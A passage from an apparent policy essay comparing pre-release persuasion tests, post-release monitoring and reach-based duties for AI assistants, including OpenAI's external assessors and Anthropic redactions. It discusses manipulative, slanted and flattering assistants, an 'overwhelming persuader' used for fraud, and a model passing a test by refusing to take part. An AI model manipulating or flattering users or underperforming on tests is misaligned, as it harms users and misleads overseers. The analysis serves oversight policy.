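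The other two organisations at OpenAI are METR and Goodfire. METR will examine misbehaviour during a large training run and the monitors meant to detect it. Goodfire studies how models work internally.

None of these assessors has agreed to study whether ChatGPT or Claude changes users' beliefs. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that the first assessments focus on models during training and internal use. Transluce comes closest, because it will review whether OpenAI's tests detect manipulative behaviour by a model, but such behaviour can be a poor predictor of whose beliefs change. No assessor's published terms include survey answers from users.

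OpenAI's arrangement is also much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Transluce says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. It can ask OpenAI for more, and will publish what it requested and whether OpenAI agreed. It can also take complaints to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the unredacted report. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but agrees that it does not fulfil Altman's promise.

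When reviewers get deeper access, the public may see less of the evidence. METR's earlier *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on an internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it redacted nothing. METR then got deeper access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk and disclose that the redactions mattered.

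This problem might be smaller for persuasion data. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other AI developers move faster, and publishing an assistant's average effect on opinions about a tax reform would not help them do that. Details of which arguments worked best would be more sensitive, because someone could use them to build a better persuader. An assessor could see those details and publish only the averages. The companies could add this work to the existing arrangements, but they would have to run the surveys first.

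### The case for keeping a gate

Open-weight models are the strongest reason to keep a test before release, because the developer can't withdraw a model once people have downloaded it. The developer also can't analyse their conversations, set up a holdout group or correct a slant in their copies. Companies that host the model could monitor their own users, but nobody would monitor the people who run it privately.

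Defenders of monitoring can answer that a downloaded model has no audience, so a campaign would still have to pay several dollars to start each conversation. That expense limits the harm from a moderately persuasive model, but not from one that could do severe damage in a handful of conversations. A better reply is that withholding a model achieves little if someone else has already published an equally persuasive one. This is a reason to compare a new open-weight model with those already available, which is itself a test before release.

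Monitoring also finds harm only after it has begun. Suppose a new version of an assistant gives bad medical advice that seriously injures one user in 100,000. If all 100 million users get it at once, 1,000 people are injured. If the company gives it to 1% of users for the first month and then stops, ten people are. A slow rollout therefore greatly reduces the number of people injured before the company finds the problem, although the company would need a good way of collecting reports to notice ten injuries among a million people. Whether the delay matters also depends on the harm. Most of a change in opinion fades within months, so correcting a slant promptly might undo much of the damage, but it would not bring back lost savings or change a vote already cast.

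The company's incentives are another reason for concern. Weeks before the EU designated ChatGPT, OpenAI announced that advertisers could place ads in it across Europe, according to Vermeulen and Lemoine. A company that sells advertising has more to lose when people use its assistant less, so it has a reason to doubt evidence that an engaging feature is harmful. But the same company would run the test before release, under pressure to launch on time. The conflict of interest supports outside checks on both the monitoring and the test. It counts somewhat more against monitoring alone, because a company that delays a launch loses time, while one that withdraws a product also disappoints existing users and in effect publicly admits an error.

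Persuasive ability could also jump, although it has not done so in any experiment with people so far. A required test before release would be insurance against such a jump, so its cost matters. A developer looking only for a very large effect could use about 200 people in each of two groups, because chance would rarely shift the result by more than 10 points. Ten such tests, covering opinions, money and secrets in several countries, would cost about $20,000 in payments to participants at $5 each. Preparing the most persuasive version of the model would cost more. To limit the danger to volunteers, the testers could begin with a few dozen people and stop if the effect was alarming.

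A model might also influence a few people in powerful positions, which no average across a population would show.

### What a poor test would cost

These arguments support requiring models to pass a test before release only if the test is accurate enough. Suppose one new model in 100 is dangerously persuasive, and a test detects 80% of those but wrongly flags 10% of the rest. Out of 1,000 models, it would stop 8 of the 10 dangerous ones and 99 harmless ones, so only about one in 13 of the stopped models would be dangerous. Developers would soon stop taking the results seriously. If the test wrongly flagged only one harmless model in 1,000, it would stop the same 8 dangerous models and about one harmless one.

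A threshold of 12 or 15 points, which is within the range of today's models, would resemble the bad test, while one of 50 points would be much closer to the good one. But a model that moved people by 30 points would pass the 50-point threshold, even though that would be a large and worrying advance. A developer could address this by also setting a lower level, perhaps 25 points, at which it would have to investigate and restrict access during the investigation, but not cancel the release.

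Holding back a harmless model can also hurt people. One GPT-5 update improved replies about emotional reliance. If a faulty persuasion test had delayed it by two months, users would have spent those months with the worse version. A strict test before release would also penalise useful persuasion, such as talking people out of conspiracy theories.

A pass can mislead if the model scored low only because it refused to take part. Executives may also treat a pass as proof that the product is safe, although the test doesn't measure the product's slant or the size of its audience. Developers should therefore publish the exact prompt, comparison group and threshold with the result, and limit their claims to those conditions.

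### Four arrangements compared

A government or company could choose among four arrangements, or combine them. In the first, the developer only tests a new model before release, measuring its maximum persuasive effect, and does nothing more once the model passes. In the second, the developer skips that test and only monitors the model's use and effects after release. In the third, the company checks for slant, flattery and manipulative replies before it launches a new model, system prompt or feature. In the fourth, a company's duties increase with its product's reach, so a company with a small product faces few requirements and one with a very large product has to run surveys, accept audits and share data.

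The table shows which harms each arrangement would catch if the company carried it out properly.

| Case | Gate only | Monitoring only | Gates on product changes | Duties that rise with reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overwhelming persuader in a hosted product | Yes | Only after the first victims | Probably not, unless the checks measure effects on people | Not while the audience is small |
| Overwhelming persuader with open weights | Yes | No | No | No |
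| Slanted assistant with 300 million users | No | Yes, with test accounts | Yes, if the slant is large enough to show up | Yes, after the audience has grown |
| Assistant that becomes slanted after release | No | Yes | Yes, if the company made the change itself | Yes, after the audience has grown |
| Flattering update to a popular assistant | No | Yes, if the change is sudden | Yes | Yes, if the duties include this check |
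| Companion app with 10,000 heavy users | No | Only if small companies must monitor | Partly | No |

The overwhelming persuader is the easiest case, because a gate stops it before any outsider can use it. With monitoring alone, a criminal could persuade a bank's staff to empty its accounts on the first day, and the company could close the criminal's account only after the money had gone. Rules based on reach would not apply to a model with a hundred users, which is far below the Digital Services Act's threshold of 45 million and the millions that Röttger and colleagues suggest.

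The slanted assistant, by contrast, passes any release test of persuasive effect, but test accounts could find the slant before or after launch. Checking before launch is better because it takes the same effort and protects the first users. Monitoring is still necessary because a slant may appear later, for example when an assistant starts searching the web and draws on one-sided sources. Duties that increase with the number of users would require the company to both test before launch and monitor afterwards. If at least 45 million of its users were in the EU, outside researchers might be able to check the results.

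Requiring a test before release would be affordable if it applied only to product changes that affect what the assistant tells people. Checking a change against 100 disputed questions costs about $25,000 in computing. If there were 50 such changes a year, the checks would cost $1.25 million, which a company with 100 million users could easily afford. Large platforms can run 10,000 experiments a year, and checking all of them would be too expensive at $250 million, but most of those experiments concern things like the colour of a button.

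The arrangements complement each other because they have different weaknesses. Every highly capable model, including those with open weights, could face a pre-release test with a high threshold. Checks on product changes could catch slant and flattery early, and surveys and audits could become compulsory as a product's audience grew.

Rules based on reach would still mostly miss the companion app, because they are based on the number of users and it has only 10,000, even if each talks to it for two hours a day. Counting time instead would help only a little. The app's total of 20,000 hours a day equals one minute each from 1.2 million people, and a popular assistant has a much larger audience than that. A regulator would need a separate rule for products that people use for hours a day, however few users they have. The rule could require makers to test how their apps respond when users say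 goodbye, and to follow a few hundred of their heaviest users for several months.
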